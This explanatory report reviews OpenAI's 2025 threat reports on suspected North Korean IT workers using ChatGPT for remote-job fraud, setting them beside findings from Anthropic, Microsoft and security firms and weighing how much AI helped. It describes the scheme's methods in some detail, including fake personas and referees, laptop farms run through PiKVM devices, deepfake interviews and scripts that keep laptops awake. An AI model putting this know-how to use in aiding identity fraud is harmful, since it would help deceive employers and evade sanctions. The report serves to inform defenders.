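# OpenAI's threat reports on North Korean IT workers using ChatGPT

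## How the remote-worker scheme works and what OpenAI can see of it

North Korea earns foreign currency by getting its people hired, under false names, into remote technical jobs at foreign companies. Governments and security firms call them DPRK (Democratic People's Republic of Korea) IT workers. Case studies in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2025) and *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) describe ChatGPT accounts that the company banned because their use resembled this fraud. The October 2025 edition, also titled *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, includes a case study of suspected North Korean operators, but it concerns malware and phishing. The two employment case studies are about three pages each, and most of the context needed to understand them comes from indictments, sanctions notices and firms that investigate the workers after they are hired.

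The workers have to lie because of sanctions. With limited exceptions, a UN Security Council resolution requires member states to send home any North Korean who earns income on their territory. The FBI's *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026), issued jointly by several governments, warned in July that a company that pays these workers may also be breaking its own country's law.

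### From persona to wages

Microsoft's *Jasper Sleet*, named after the company's term for the North Korean programme, gives the fullest account of the stages in order. A worker begins with a persona, the invented or stolen identity they will use to apply. Personas can also vouch for an applicant, for example as a made-up former manager. Some workers steal a real person's name, birth date and national identification number, while others rent these details from someone willing or buy papers from a forgery service. The identity has to fit the employer's country, so a worker applying for a job in the United States poses as an American. The worker then gives the persona a history by creating an email address, a LinkedIn profile and a portfolio on GitHub, the site where programmers publish code.

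Keeping the personas separate takes clerical work. Recorded Future, a security firm, studied several groups of workers probably based in China. Its report, *PurpleDelta's Fraudulent Employment Operations*, counted at least 22 personas, and one operator was running at least four at once.

The operators then apply for jobs in bulk. Many applications go through staffing companies, which Microsoft considers the easiest way in, and others go through freelance marketplaces. One of the groups that Recorded Future followed applied to more than 1,100 companies between late 2024 and early 2025. Some operators sent 60 or more applications a day and kept spreadsheets of which persona had applied where, since they sometimes tried for the same job under several names. Others pay freelancers in South Asia and West Africa to fill in as many applications as possible in a given period, according to the FBI's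 October alert, *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (2026).

Workers rehearse for interviews from scripts, which include a reason why the applicant can only work remotely. Some pay a stand-in to take the interview. The background check is harder to pass from abroad, so at this stage the scheme depends on a facilitator in the employer's country who lends an identity, receives a company laptop or passes on wages. Facilitators help to get forged or stolen driving licences, social security cards and passports through online checking services. The FBI's October list of what Americans now do for pay also includes appearing on camera, sitting in on meetings, giving fingerprints and taking urine tests. Not all of them know whom they are helping, and the FBI believes that the workers deliberately look for people short of money.

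Once the worker is hired under the persona, the employer ships a laptop to an address the worker supplies, usually the facilitator's. A home or office where a facilitator keeps such laptops running is called a laptop farm. The laptop connects to the company from the town where the employer expects the worker to be, while the worker controls it from another country. The worker can do this with ordinary remote desktop software such as AnyDesk, or with a small device that plugs into the laptop and relays its screen, keyboard and mouse over the internet.

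*Insights into Suspected DPRK Workers*, by the security firm Huntress, traces the movements of one such laptop in July 2026. An outside IT provider set it up for a financial services company on 24 July, and it had apparently reached its first address by the 27th. On the 31st it spent hours connected to a travel router, perhaps because someone was moving it again, and then joined a home wireless network. A little over four hours later, somebody plugged in a PiKVM, one of these remote-control devices, which works even before the laptop's operating system has started. Within 15 minutes the laptop had switched to a wired connection, and it never used wireless again. Huntress took this as a possible sign that the laptop now had a permanent place in a laptop farm.

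The FBI reports that workers now prefer many laptop farms with few laptops at each, so that they lose fewer in a single raid. Raids in Texas in late September fit that description. *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms* (Greig, 2026) reports that federal agents searched more than 40 homes and seized 187 laptops and other devices, on average fewer than five per home.

Once hired, the workers often do real work. Some employers told Microsoft that these were among their most talented staff. But Recorded Future observed operators interviewing for jobs under one name when they were due in meetings with an employer who knew them by another, and managers complained about the absences. A growing number of workers win the job and then pay a freelancer in Pakistan, India, Nigeria or a neighbouring country a fraction of the salary to do it. This makes it harder to judge who is behind an activity,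 and with how much confidence (known as attribution), because the person at the keyboard may have no link to North Korea beyond being paid by someone whose identity they don't know. The job also gives workers access to company data, which some steal and some threaten to publish unless the employer pays.

The wages then have to reach Pyongyang. Workers tend to avoid direct deposit in their own name. They either ask for cryptocurrency or give the employer the bank account of a third party, who keeps a cut and sends the rest abroad. The U.S. Treasury Department's March 2026 sanctions announcement, *Treasury Sanctions Facilitators of DPRK IT Worker Fraud Targeting U.S. Businesses*, named the head of a Vietnamese company who had converted about $2.5 million into cryptocurrency for North Koreans in two years, some of it from IT workers. Workers abroad live in delegations, each under a leader. Greig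 (2026), in *US sanctions Russians, North Koreans for laundering IT worker earnings*, described a leader in Russia who, according to the Treasury, had to make sure the workers met their earnings targets. The FBI estimates that the state receives 85 to 90% of the workers' earnings.

### Size and recent spread

The US Treasury estimates that the scheme brought in nearly $800 million in 2024, but it published the figure without explaining its method. The sums in criminal cases are far smaller. In a January 2025 indictment, US prosecutors traced at least $866,255 to ten of the at least 64 companies that the defendants had infiltrated. Another US indictment, from October 2026, alleges more than $3 million from about 70 companies. These cases cover only the part of the scheme that investigators have found, so they neither confirm the estimate nor count against it.

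The workers still mainly do software work, but they now take other kinds of jobs too. In 2026 Huntress helped clients identify five likely North Korean workers, in jobs that included IT, sales and marketing, and medicine. Three were at one Australian healthcare organisation, posing as Chinese nationals. Two of those three had supplied passports that were issued one day apart in the same city and photographed within eight minutes of each other. The sales and marketing employee, at a different company, had used what was probably a real person's identity with an altered photograph.

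Five people at one firm's clients are not enough to establish how common this is, but their cases show that employers can encounter the scheme even when they aren't hiring programmers. The interest in healthcare companies began a little before these cases, since about a tenth of the companies on Recorded Future's list from 2024 and 2025 were in healthcare or biotechnology.

### How OpenAI makes its threat reports

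OpenAI began its public threat reporting in February 2024 with *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors*. Working with Microsoft, it had closed accounts belonging to five state-linked hacking groups. One was a North Korean group that Microsoft calls Emerald Sleet, which used its accounts to look up defence experts and draft phishing messages. There was no sign of job fraud. OpenAI describes itself as the first AI lab to publish reports of this kind. By October 2025 it had reported on more than 40 networks.

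An investigation can start from OpenAI's own detection or from a tip. A tip from Meta, for example, led to one set of bans over an online scam in Cambodia. OpenAI's investigators, who also use its models to follow up leads, then look for related accounts. They have to rely on patterns because they can learn so little from a single prompt. OpenAI's October 2025 report describes a "gray zone" of requests, such as translating a text or modifying code, that could come from anyone. A request for a cover letter is presumably among the most ambiguous.

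Two cases unrelated to job fraud show the kinds of evidence that can help identify who is behind an account. In one, from February 2025, the users wrote in Chinese, were active during mainland Chinese business hours and sent prompts at a pace that suggested manual typing, so OpenAI concluded that they were likely in China. In the other, from October, the email address behind a ChatGPT account had reportedly also sent phishing messages. When investigators have enough evidence, OpenAI bans the accounts, shares its findings with other companies and sometimes with the authorities, and writes up some of the cases.

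OpenAI argues that AI companies have an unusual view of such operations. It describes email and hosting providers as upstream of them, and social networks and websites, where the finished product appears, as downstream. In between, the same person may use a chatbot for many tasks, and the company that runs it can see those tasks together. In the remote-worker scheme, one account could show the résumé, the interview answer and the message to a facilitator.

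OpenAI can see only the prompts, outputs and account data from its own service. It cannot tell from these whether a worker sent the résumé, whether an employer made an offer, or who received the salary. Huntress, by contrast, could date the arrival of a PiKVM because it had software on the employer's laptop. Recorded Future had recordings of interviews and concluded that the operators it tracked very probably held jobs at ten or more organisations. OpenAI had neither kind of evidence, and in its February 2025 case study it acknowledged seeing "only a small portion" of the activity.

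OpenAI also doesn't see what the same people do with other companies' models. It reported in October 2025 that the actors it bans increasingly appear to use several models, and it discussed this again in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026). So if a task is missing from the ChatGPT accounts, the workers may have done it by hand, with a rival's model, or not at all.

The 2025 case studies share a layout of four headings:

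- **Actor** is the attribution: whom OpenAI banned, who it thinks they are, and how sure it is.
- **Behavior** covers how they operated, including the tools they used and the division of labour among accounts.
- **Completions** deals with what they got from the model. A completion is the text or code that a model returns in answer to a prompt.
- **Impact** is for the effect on the world outside ChatGPT, along with what OpenAI did about the accounts.

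How much OpenAI can report about an operation's impact depends on the kind of abuse. In June 2025 it described a network, likely Chinese, that posted political comments on social media. OpenAI could count 25,000 likes on two TikTok videos, though it warned that many of them might be fake, and it could rate the operation on a published six-point scale of influence. Job fraud has no comparable public measure. It results in job offers and salaries, which employers and banks can see but OpenAI cannot, and the company declined to judge the impact in both employment case studies.

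### What "uplift" means

The uplift ChatGPT gave the workers is how much more they achieved with it than they would have without it. An efficiency gain is uplift that lets someone do the same things faster, more cheaply or more often, while a capability gain lets them do something they otherwise could not. For example, a chatbot that drafts a letter in French gives a fluent French speaker an efficiency gain and someone who knows no French a capability gain.

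The chatbot's logs of those two sessions might be identical. The sessions differ in what each person could have done without the chatbot, and a log of prompts and outputs contains at best indirect evidence of that.

OpenAI has made a similar distinction in its own reports, though about hacking. In 2024 it wrote that GPT-4, its leading model at the time, offered "only limited, incremental capabilities" for malicious cybersecurity tasks beyond what people could already do with public, non-AI tools. In October 2025 it judged that one group of Chinese-language hackers had mainly sought "incremental efficiency" in work they already did, and that its model had given them no new offensive capabilities. The 2024 comparison differs slightly from uplift as defined here, because uplift depends on the particular actor, who may not know how to use the public tools.

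## What OpenAI reported in February, June and October 2025

OpenAI described the job fraud in its threat reports of February 2025 and 5 June 2025. The two case studies cover much the same behaviour, but by June some of the people behind the accounts were trying to automate the work and had apparently hired others to help with it.

### February: help at every stage of hiring

The people behind the accounts that OpenAI banned in February had used ChatGPT for nearly every stage of the scheme, starting with job applications. They produced résumés, cover letters and online job profiles for applicants who did not exist, and often tailored them to a particular job listing. In June, OpenAI added that many of these fictitious applicants were presented as living in the United States and having worked at prominent companies.

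To back up the invented careers, the accounts also created what OpenAI called "support" personas, which gave references for the applicants and recommended them for jobs. An employer who checked a fake résumé might hear back from a referee the same accounts had made up.

The account operators also used ChatGPT to write social media posts recruiting facilitators to host laptops or lend their identities. OpenAI reproduced one post that had appeared on a social networking site, and thought it was meant to recruit Americans who would not know what they were helping with. OpenAI also found some of the accounts' content on LinkedIn but knew little about where the rest went.

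The applicants appear to have used ChatGPT in interviews to answer technical questions and "behavioral" ones, which ask how a candidate has handled a situation at work. OpenAI did not see them use its speech-to-speech tools, which take spoken input and reply aloud. They may have read written answers aloud, though OpenAI did not describe how the questions reached the model.

OpenAI wrote that some of the users then appeared to have gained employment. These users asked ChatGPT to write code, solve technical problems and draft messages to coworkers. They also asked for cover stories to explain why they avoided video calls, worked irregular hours or had logged in from a country the company did not allow. People rarely need such excuses unless they have an employer, so these prompts are the closest thing in either case study to evidence that some applications succeeded, though they don't show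 how many did.

OpenAI banned "dozens of accounts", the only figure it gave for the job fraud in either report. The number of workers is hard to estimate from this. Recorded Future saw one operator running at least four personas, and such a person might well have several ChatGPT accounts. People may also share accounts, as OpenAI suspected in a Chinese surveillance case in the same February report.

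### June: automation and hired help

In February, OpenAI described people writing prompts by hand to create their personas. By June, some were running scripts that repeatedly prompted the model for résumés based on a job description, a skills template and a persona's profile. The scripts also produced matching work histories, educational backgrounds and references, according to OpenAI. The same users asked about building tools to track their applications. The groups that Recorded Future studied used spreadsheets for this.

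It is unclear how far the automation got. OpenAI wrote in one passage that the actors "attempted some degree of automated generation", and in another that they used automation loops to produce credible résumés "at scale". Neither passage gives a count of résumés, so the first, more cautious wording is safer to rely on.

OpenAI thought the accounts in its June report probably belonged either to core operators, who ran the schemes, or to contractors, who apparently worked for them by applying for jobs or handling equipment. The core operators automated the résumés. They also wrote what looked like advertisements for contractors in various parts of the world, and texts about recruiting people in the United States to receive company laptops. The suspected contractors used ChatGPT to complete job applications and to write what looked like messages to the core operators, asking about payments and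 the personas they were applying under. These messages are better evidence of a division of labour than the résumés, because they suggest that one person was working for another.

OpenAI saw signs that operators in Africa were posing as job applicants, while the people recruited to run laptops were in North America. It did not name any African country or describe the signs. Its suspicion fits what the FBI reported 16 months later, in October 2026, about paid freelancers in West Africa filling in applications for the workers.

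The core operators also asked about private networking tools and about software and hardware for capturing live video or feeding it into a call. OpenAI warned that such tools could help someone keep a hidden connection to a company's systems or try to get past video identity checks. It did not report that anyone had succeeded at either. Other requests were about making a company laptop appear to be in the employer's country. The model also helped write small programs that move a mouse automatically or keep a computer awake, possibly for laptops the workers controlled from abroad.

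Interview help had also become more specific. Users uploaded a résumé and asked for answers based on it, including answers to questions an interviewer was asking them at that moment. They used ChatGPT for the coding assignments that many employers use to test applicants.

OpenAI listed these activities in a table and gave each a category from a framework for classifying how attackers use language models. The requests about a laptop's location, for instance, came under "LLM-Enhanced Anomaly Detection Evasion". The category describes the purpose of a request, not whether the model's advice was good or whether an employer's security software failed to notice the laptop. OpenAI didn't say whether ChatGPT had refused any of the requests in the job-fraud cases, although it mentioned refusals when it wrote about hackers in February and October.

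The two case studies don't establish whether the automation was new in June or was already going on in February, in accounts that OpenAI hadn't yet found. OpenAI encouraged reading them as a before and an after by writing in June of what it had "previously" observed "these actors" doing. But it described the June activity as several suspected campaigns and did not explain how they were connected to the earlier accounts.

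### The link to North Korea

In both case studies, OpenAI linked the activity to North Korea because it resembled public accounts of an IT worker scheme. In February OpenAI wrote that the activity was consistent with methods that Microsoft and Google had attributed to an IT worker scheme "potentially connected to North Korea". In June it again compared the activity with public accounts of the scheme, this time including a US indictment of fourteen North Koreans. Both times it said it could not determine the actors' locations or nationalities.

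OpenAI was also cautious about calling the activity fraud. It said the February accounts were "potentially" used for a deceptive scheme and the June accounts supported "what may be fraudulent" applications. Later in the June case study, it said it had determined that the actors tried to use its models for a deceptive operation, but it never became firmer about the link to North Korea.

The resemblance is still some evidence of a connection, because the combination of behaviours is unusual. Many people embellish a résumé, and some secretly hold two remote jobs and lie about their hours, but few also invent referees, borrow identities for background checks and look for strangers to keep company laptops running.

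The evidence is weaker for the contractors, who may not know who they are working for. Also, if investigators identify DPRK IT workers by how closely they match published descriptions, they will tend to miss those who work differently.

OpenAI may have had evidence it chose not to publish. Unlike in its Chinese cases, it did not report the language of the prompts or the hours of activity.

### What OpenAI said about ChatGPT's effect

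OpenAI described the effect of ChatGPT on the scheme mainly in one sentence of its June case study, writing that the actors "likely built AI into every step of their process to increase their efficiency" and that this had also increased their exposure.

Taken literally, the part about efficiency describes what the actors hoped for. The word "also" suggests that OpenAI thought they had achieved it, and ChatGPT very likely saved them some time, since it can draft a tailored cover letter in seconds. But OpenAI did not say how much time they saved, how many more applications they sent, or whether they won more jobs. It did not compare their work with and without ChatGPT, or say whether ChatGPT had enabled any of them to do something they otherwise couldn't, such as pass an interview. Anthropic has said much more on this last point.

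OpenAI's reports include no measurement of how much ChatGPT helped the workers. The case studies are good evidence of what the workers wanted help with. It is reasonable to infer that ChatGPT was useful, since they kept using it for so many tasks, but the help could have ranged from slightly improving their cover letters to enabling them to hold jobs they could not have held on their own.

The claim about exposure is better supported, because it concerns something OpenAI could observe directly. The actors used ChatGPT at each stage of their work, which let OpenAI see how they operated and share what it learned with other companies and the authorities. OpenAI did not report that this information had led any employer to dismiss a worker or the police to find a laptop farm. The bans may have been only a temporary obstacle. In another case in the same June report, about political comments in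 the Philippines, OpenAI believed that the people it had banned tried several times to come back.

OpenAI wrote in June 2025 that it could not assess whether the fraud worked without information from others. It has sometimes published figures from scammers' own messages with a warning. Its February 2026 report described a romance scam, very probably run from Cambodia, whose operators' inputs suggested that they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking in thousands of dollars a day, though OpenAI said it could not verify this. The suspected contractors in the June 2025 case had also asked about payments, but OpenAI did not publish any sums, so there is not even an unverified figure for what the ChatGPT users earned.

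### The October report is about hacking

OpenAI released its next threat report on 7 October 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details expanding efforts to disrupt malicious use of AI* (2025). The report covers hacking, scams, covert influence campaigns and the use of OpenAI's models by people apparently linked to the Chinese government, but has no case study of job fraud. It mentions job applications in passing when it describes a Russian-speaking malware developer, who automated "scripted job applications" among other routine tasks. OpenAI did not connect this person with North Korea.

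The case study on suspected North Koreans covers a group of accounts whose users wrote mainly in Korean. They asked for help with malware and with command and control, the systems hackers use to direct infected computers. They also worked on scripts to extract saved passwords and cookies from browsers, and drafted phishing emails in Korean that imitated messages from government bodies or financial companies. Many of these emails were about cryptocurrency. Each account seemed to have its own narrow task, such as converting browser extensions from Chrome to Safari.

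OpenAI published more evidence about who these people were than it had about the job applicants. Besides the language, it reported that their activity fitted the time zones of Korea and China, and that some technical traces overlapped with a report by the security firm Trellix on phishing attacks against South Korean diplomatic missions. Yet OpenAI wrote that it was "not able to independently make an attribution", and noted that it blocks access to its services from North Korea. It found no evidence that its models had produced the malware that Trellix described.

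OpenAI was much more definite about ChatGPT's effect in this case than it had been about the job fraud. It found no evidence that access to its models "enabled novel capabilities beyond what is already publicly available". It reached the same conclusion about the other hacking cases in the October report, and said its models had consistently refused openly malicious requests.

The February report contains a similar finding, which is even easier to misapply to job fraud because the same report describes the first job-fraud case. In a separate case study, OpenAI described how a tip from an industry partner led it to accounts potentially associated with two known North Korean hacking groups. The users wanted help with debugging code, breaking into computers by guessing remote-login passwords, and phishing people who traded cryptocurrency. OpenAI concluded that the model either refused or gave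 answers that offered no novel capability.

That investigation also produced indicators of compromise, technical traces that let others detect the same actor. While debugging their code, the hackers revealed web addresses that held malicious programs unknown to security companies at the time. OpenAI submitted the addresses to an online scanning service, and several security products now detect the programs. Neither job-fraud case study includes comparable indicators.

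OpenAI's findings about hacking can't be applied to the job fraud. They concern malware, phishing and similar work, and OpenAI compared the model's help with what anyone could find in public sources. That comparison is sensible for malware, since a hacker can copy published code. It is much less useful for judging how the model helps a worker who struggles with English, because public sources offer plenty of interview advice but can't provide a fluent answer to an unexpected question while the interviewer waits.

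Novelty also matters less in job fraud. A worker who can write many more cover letters in a day has more chances of being hired, so ChatGPT could help the scheme a good deal without offering a novel capability. The job-fraud case studies lack a finding of no novel capability, but that doesn't mean OpenAI found one.

### OpenAI's reports since 2025

OpenAI does not appear to have returned to the job fraud in 2026. Its 25 February report has eight case studies, all about scams, influence campaigns or suspicious approaches to people in the United States. In June, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) covered only campaigns from China.

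OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (31 July 2026) describes a different kind of deceptive recruitment, in which the fraudsters advertised jobs rather than applying for them as DPRK IT workers do. A network in Cambodia used ChatGPT to make advertisements for "chatter" jobs that promised flights, meals and accommodation. Some of its users' conversations suggested that workers were being held and forced to run scams.

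The threat reports that followed were again about influence campaigns. OpenAI published *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) in August and *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, on Russian and Iranian campaigns, in October. None of the August and September headlines on OpenAI's *Security* news page is about job fraud.

OpenAI has reprinted three case studies on its website with dates that could mislead readers about when it learned what. It reprinted the February 2025 case study as *Deceptive Employment Scheme* (2025), dated 1 February. The reprint of the June case study has the same main title and is dated 1 June, although the June report came out on 5 June. The reprint of the Korean-language hacking case, *Cyber Operation* (2025), is dated 1 October, six days before the report it comes from. None of the three reprints adds any findings.

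OpenAI's latest published account of how DPRK IT workers use ChatGPT is therefore from June 2025. The company writes up only some of its cases, so the lack of a later account is no evidence that the workers have stopped. Its observations from early 2025, including the absence of speech-to-speech tools, may well be out of date, because it has released several generations of models since then.

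## Does AI speed up the scheme or replace the workers' skills?

OpenAI suggested only that AI had made the workers more efficient. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, went much further in its August 2025 *Threat Intelligence Report*, attributing a "complete dependency on AI" in technical roles to a group of North Korean operators. If that is right, AI lets these workers do technical work they otherwise couldn't, and North Korea can now staff the scheme with people who can't program.

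### Anthropic's case for a capability gain

North Korea used to pick its IT workers young and train them for years at places such as Kim Il Sung University and Kim Chaek University of Technology. Anthropic thinks this probably limited the scheme, since the state could send out only as many workers as it could train. The operators Anthropic banned did not appear able to write code, fix bugs or write a professional email without Claude, but they were passing technical interviews and doing work that satisfied their employers. Anthropic concluded that Claude and other models had "effectively removed this constraint".

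Anthropic also published a breakdown of what the operators used Claude for:

- 61% was frontend development, meaning the parts of a website or app that users see.
- 26% was general programming and scripting.
- 10% was interview preparation.
- 3% was backend development, meaning the servers and databases behind a site.

Anthropic also classed about 80% of the use as consistent with active employment. So most of the use it saw came after the workers were hired, whereas OpenAI's case studies are largely about getting hired. If the 80% for employment and the 90% for coding are shares of the same use, at least 10% of that use was coding outside a job, perhaps for employers' tests or portfolios.

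These percentages show which tasks the operators used Claude for, and skilled programmers who gave it their routine work could have produced the same percentages. They also don't measure how much of the operators' total work Claude did, because backend code that an operator wrote unaided would not appear in Claude's logs.

The breakdown's four categories add up to 100%, but none is for the emails and workplace messages that Anthropic thinks the operators couldn't manage alone, or for the personas they built. Anthropic must have either left those uses out or filed them under another heading. It also did not explain whether it was counting messages, conversations or accounts.

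Its evidence about the jobs is even weaker. It relied on public reporting for the claim that the operators worked at Fortune 500 companies, and it did not explain its basis for saying that employers were satisfied. The argument needs to show both that the operators were unskilled and that the chatbot's code kept them employed, because an unskilled person asking a chatbot for code is otherwise unremarkable.

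### The very basic questions

Anthropic's best evidence is a set of questions that a professional programmer seems unlikely to ask. It labelled them "simulated", so they are presumably reconstructions. They include how to check whether the programming language Go is installed, what a standard database address means, how to use Outlook, and how to set up a software project. Someone also asked what ^_^ (a smiling face) means, and someone else was puzzled by a cheerful message about a picnic.

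Basic questions are better evidence of the workers' skills than the percentages are. A good programmer might ask for a whole page of code to save an hour, so we can infer little about skill from such a request. But a good programmer would rarely need to ask what a database address is.

The examples vary a lot by this standard, though. The database question is fairly strong evidence of missing skills if it came from someone employed as an experienced developer. The Go question is weaker evidence, because a Python programmer on their first Go project might well ask it. Anthropic also included a question about running Kafka (a system for passing data between programs) on Kubernetes (which manages software across many machines). Plenty of competent engineers would want help with that. Someone who grew up in North Korea could also write excellent code and still not understand Outlook or picnics.

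Anthropic did not report how many accounts were used to ask questions like these. It found the accounts through public reporting on the scheme and then private tips from other organisations, so its sample may lean towards workers whose carelessness had already attracted attention. The sample also excludes workers who did not use Claude, and either group may not be typical in skill.

Another case in the same report shows that heavy reliance on Claude doesn't imply inability. Anthropic described a Russian-speaking malware developer who knew the inner workings of Windows well but still "relied heavily on Claude for implementation". With the North Korean operators, it treated reliance as a sign that they lacked the skill, and its wording became more certain. In the opening summary they "appear unable" to do basic technical tasks, but by the end they "cannot" build basic frontend components without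 step-by-step guidance. The evidence in between does not rule out that they only appeared unable.

### Teams, callers and colleagues

Another possible explanation for the basic questions is that some people in the scheme were never supposed to be programmers. *The Women Behind North Korea's IT Worker Operations* (Hayden McKenzie, 2026) follows a recruit called Jasmine through her first three weeks in a North Korean cell. McKenzie, an independent researcher, had talked their way into the group's Slack workspaces. Jasmine had no technical skills and had never been to a job interview. The cell wanted her as a "caller", someone who speaks English well enough to attend interviews and client meetings, and within days it had booked her to meet a client's chief executive. Other operatives did the technical work.

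If a caller like Jasmine had a Claude account, its logs might be full of questions as basic as Anthropic's examples. A reader could correctly conclude from them that she couldn't program, but not that the cell had no programmers.

Programmers in the scheme help each other too. Recorded Future watched an operator chat on Telegram during a team meeting at one employer with someone who was apparently helping with the work. The helper would be away for a birthday and advised the operator to find an easy assignment in the meantime. During the same meeting, another Telegram user asked the operator for urgent help.

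This complicates any claim of uplift, because a worker who loses access to Claude may be able to ask a colleague instead. That is slower and takes up the time of someone who could be earning a second salary. So the same use of Claude could let a worker do a task they couldn't do alone while only making the cell more efficient, since the cell could have got the task done either way. Most of Anthropic's evidence is about individual workers, although its argument about training is about the whole scheme.

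### What the workers can and can't do

Recorded Future's interview recordings show the workers' abilities more directly than chat logs do. Software transcribed the interviewer's question, and the operator pasted it into ChatGPT and read out the reply. On many occasions, the operators repeated the reply word for word even when it was wrong. Recorded Future took this as a sign of poor English, a lack of expertise, or both.

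Someone who can't tell that an answer is wrong probably couldn't have produced a good one unaided, so failing to notice wrong answers is decent evidence of a capability gain. It doesn't show that the gain was enough to get them hired, since a confidently wrong answer may have lost them the job. The operators also set up a customised version of ChatGPT for each persona, to fit its answers to the persona's backstory, and some set up other versions to help with their work after they were hired.

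Recorded Future also saw a manager praise an operator's coding in the same conversation as a complaint about a last-minute absence. The good code could have come from the operator, a colleague or ChatGPT.

CrowdStrike, a security firm that knew of 320 cases in a year, also thinks the workers need AI, but mainly for other reasons. Tom's Hardware's *CrowdStrike report details scale of North Korea's use of AI* quotes the firm's view that the workers are not fluent in English, probably hold three or four jobs at once and "require GenAI to complete their work". Fluent English from a chatbot may well be a capability gain. The extra jobs are harder to classify, but if someone could do one job unaided and does four with a chatbot, that is an efficiency gain, even if their wages quadruple.

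Okta, a company that manages logins for other businesses, found that workers typically used chatbots to learn new programming languages and other skills that a position required, according to The Record. A programmer who learns some Go this way keeps that knowledge even if the chatbot's maker closes the account, whereas Anthropic thinks the operators it banned only simulated competence.

The governments that track the scheme still describe the workers as skilled. In the joint alert that the FBI published in July 2026, almost a year after Anthropic's report, they wrote that the workers often have "high-level skills" in IT and that some earn money by trading currencies with automated systems they developed themselves. The governments see AI as a way for the workers to hide their identities and expand their activities. They list clumsy machine translation as a warning sign in a profile, but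 add that language models can now produce convincing text in a second language.

An alert like this doesn't measure workers' ability, and governments tend to reuse wording across alerts. Still, it makes it seem unlikely that people who can't program have largely replaced the trained workers. The evidence that AI makes people in the scheme more capable is strongest for English and for answering interview questions. It also supports a gain in programming ability for some of them, but nobody has shown how many.

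### Microsoft's account: faster and better disguised

Microsoft reported in June 2025 that it had first seen the workers using AI in 2024. In March 2026 it called AI a "force multiplier" for malicious actors generally, with people still choosing the goals and targets. Its main example was the North Korean programme, Jasper Sleet, whose workers use AI to get and keep jobs.

Much of the AI use that Microsoft described before the hiring stage is clerical work that the workers could do by hand, but more slowly. They ask chatbots for names that suit a persona's supposed background and for matching email address formats. They also use chatbots to extract the required skills from job postings so that they can tailor a persona to the vacancy.

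It is less clear whether altered photos and voices speed up the scheme or replace workers' skills. Microsoft found workers using Faceswap to put their own faces into stolen identity documents and to make polished portraits for résumés, sometimes with nearly the same photo for several personas. Since some workers buy forged papers anyway, Faceswap may mostly make forgery cheaper and quicker. Voice-changing software hides an accent during an interview, which a worker could not do just by spending more time on the application. Some workers pay a stand-in instead. Okta's *How AI services power the DPRK's IT contracting scams* (2025) describes suspected North Korean personas using real-time deepfake video in interviews.

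Once hired, the workers use chatbots to translate messages, keep a persona's tone consistent and answer technical questions. Microsoft thinks this lets them meet expectations "even in unfamiliar domains". That would be a capability gain, but a much smaller one than Anthropic describes, because it would help competent programmers cope with unfamiliar systems rather than let people who can't program do programming jobs.

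Microsoft gave no figures for how many more jobs the workers win this way or how much longer they keep them. CyberScoop's *Microsoft warns North Korean threat groups are scaling up fake worker schemes* described the aim as getting workers hired "for longer durations", but didn't give a length either.

On 29 October 2026 Microsoft published an update, *Tracking AI adoption in North Korean threat actor tradecraft*. According to IntelFusions' summary, *North Korea's hackers have woven AI into daily operations* (2026), Microsoft ranked North Korean groups on a four-stage scale: emerging, expanding, accelerating and operationalized. It put Jasper Sleet and two other groups in the top stage, where AI is part of a group's whole workflow. Microsoft judged that people still direct the operations, and IntelFusions described the change as old goals pursued far faster.

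The scale measures how widely a group uses AI, and a group could use AI for everything and gain only a little each time. The most concrete evidence of speed in IntelFusions' summary is about hackers. Microsoft found more than 100 phishing documents from a group it calls Onyx Sleet, and the files' metadata showed the group had produced dozens at a time within minutes. The summary has no comparable timings for the IT workers' résumés.

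### The scheme before ChatGPT

The scheme was running long before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. OpenAI compared the accounts it reported in June 2025 with a US indictment of fourteen North Koreans. The indictment covers a conspiracy that allegedly ran from about April 2017 to March 2023 and earned at least $88 million. Only about the last four months of that period came after ChatGPT's release.

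State of the Nation Now's *Inside North Korea's Shadow Workforce* (2026) cites a US government finding that more than 300 American companies, including several in the Fortune 500, unknowingly employed North Korean IT workers between 2020 and 2022. The workers also tried to get into two federal agencies.

This weakens one part of Anthropic's argument, because jobs at Fortune 500 companies can't be a sign of what AI has made possible if workers were already getting them in 2020. It doesn't refute Anthropic's claim that AI has let less skilled people join the scheme, since Anthropic agrees that North Korea's trained programmers managed without AI.

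Revenue estimates are weak evidence of AI's effect on the scheme. A UN panel earlier estimated revenue at between $250 million and $600 million a year, and the US Treasury put the 2024 figure at nearly $800 million. Revenue could have risen by only a third or more than tripled, depending on where in the UN's range it started. The two bodies may also have counted differently, and even a real increase could have come from more facilitators or more remote jobs.

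### What a measure of uplift would need

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) divides uplift into speed, scale and depth. A hypothetical example shows why speed alone is a poor measure of how many jobs the workers win.

Suppose a worker has ten hours to apply for jobs. Each application takes 30 minutes by hand, so the worker sends 20. Each takes five minutes with a chatbot, so the worker sends 120. Suppose also that one application in 100 leads to a job. Employers might then receive so many applications that only one in 500 succeeds. The last column of the table gives the average number of jobs the worker could expect from the ten hours.

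| Invented case | Applications | Success rate | Expected jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand, before the flood | 20 | 1 in 100 | 0.2 |
| With AI, before the flood | 120 | 1 in 100 | 1.2 |
| By hand, after the flood | 20 | 1 in 500 | 0.04 |
| With AI, after the flood | 120 | 1 in 500 | 0.24 |

AI multiplies an individual worker's expected jobs by six both before and after the flood. After the flood, a worker using AI can expect 0.24 jobs, hardly more than the 0.2 that the same worker could have expected by hand before it. A worker still applying by hand can then expect only 0.04.

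The right comparison for the whole scheme depends on who caused the flood of applications. If ordinary applicants with chatbots caused it, the North Koreans would have faced the lower success rate even without using AI, so AI has multiplied their expected jobs by six. If the North Koreans caused it, AI has increased their expected jobs by only a fifth.

ITPro's *The scale of PurpleDelta's operation is easy to miss* reported in August 2026 that the fake workers were sending more applications than companies could keep up with. The effect on their success rate is unclear. Overwhelmed recruiters might reject more applications unread, or they might check promising candidates less carefully, which would help someone with a false identity.

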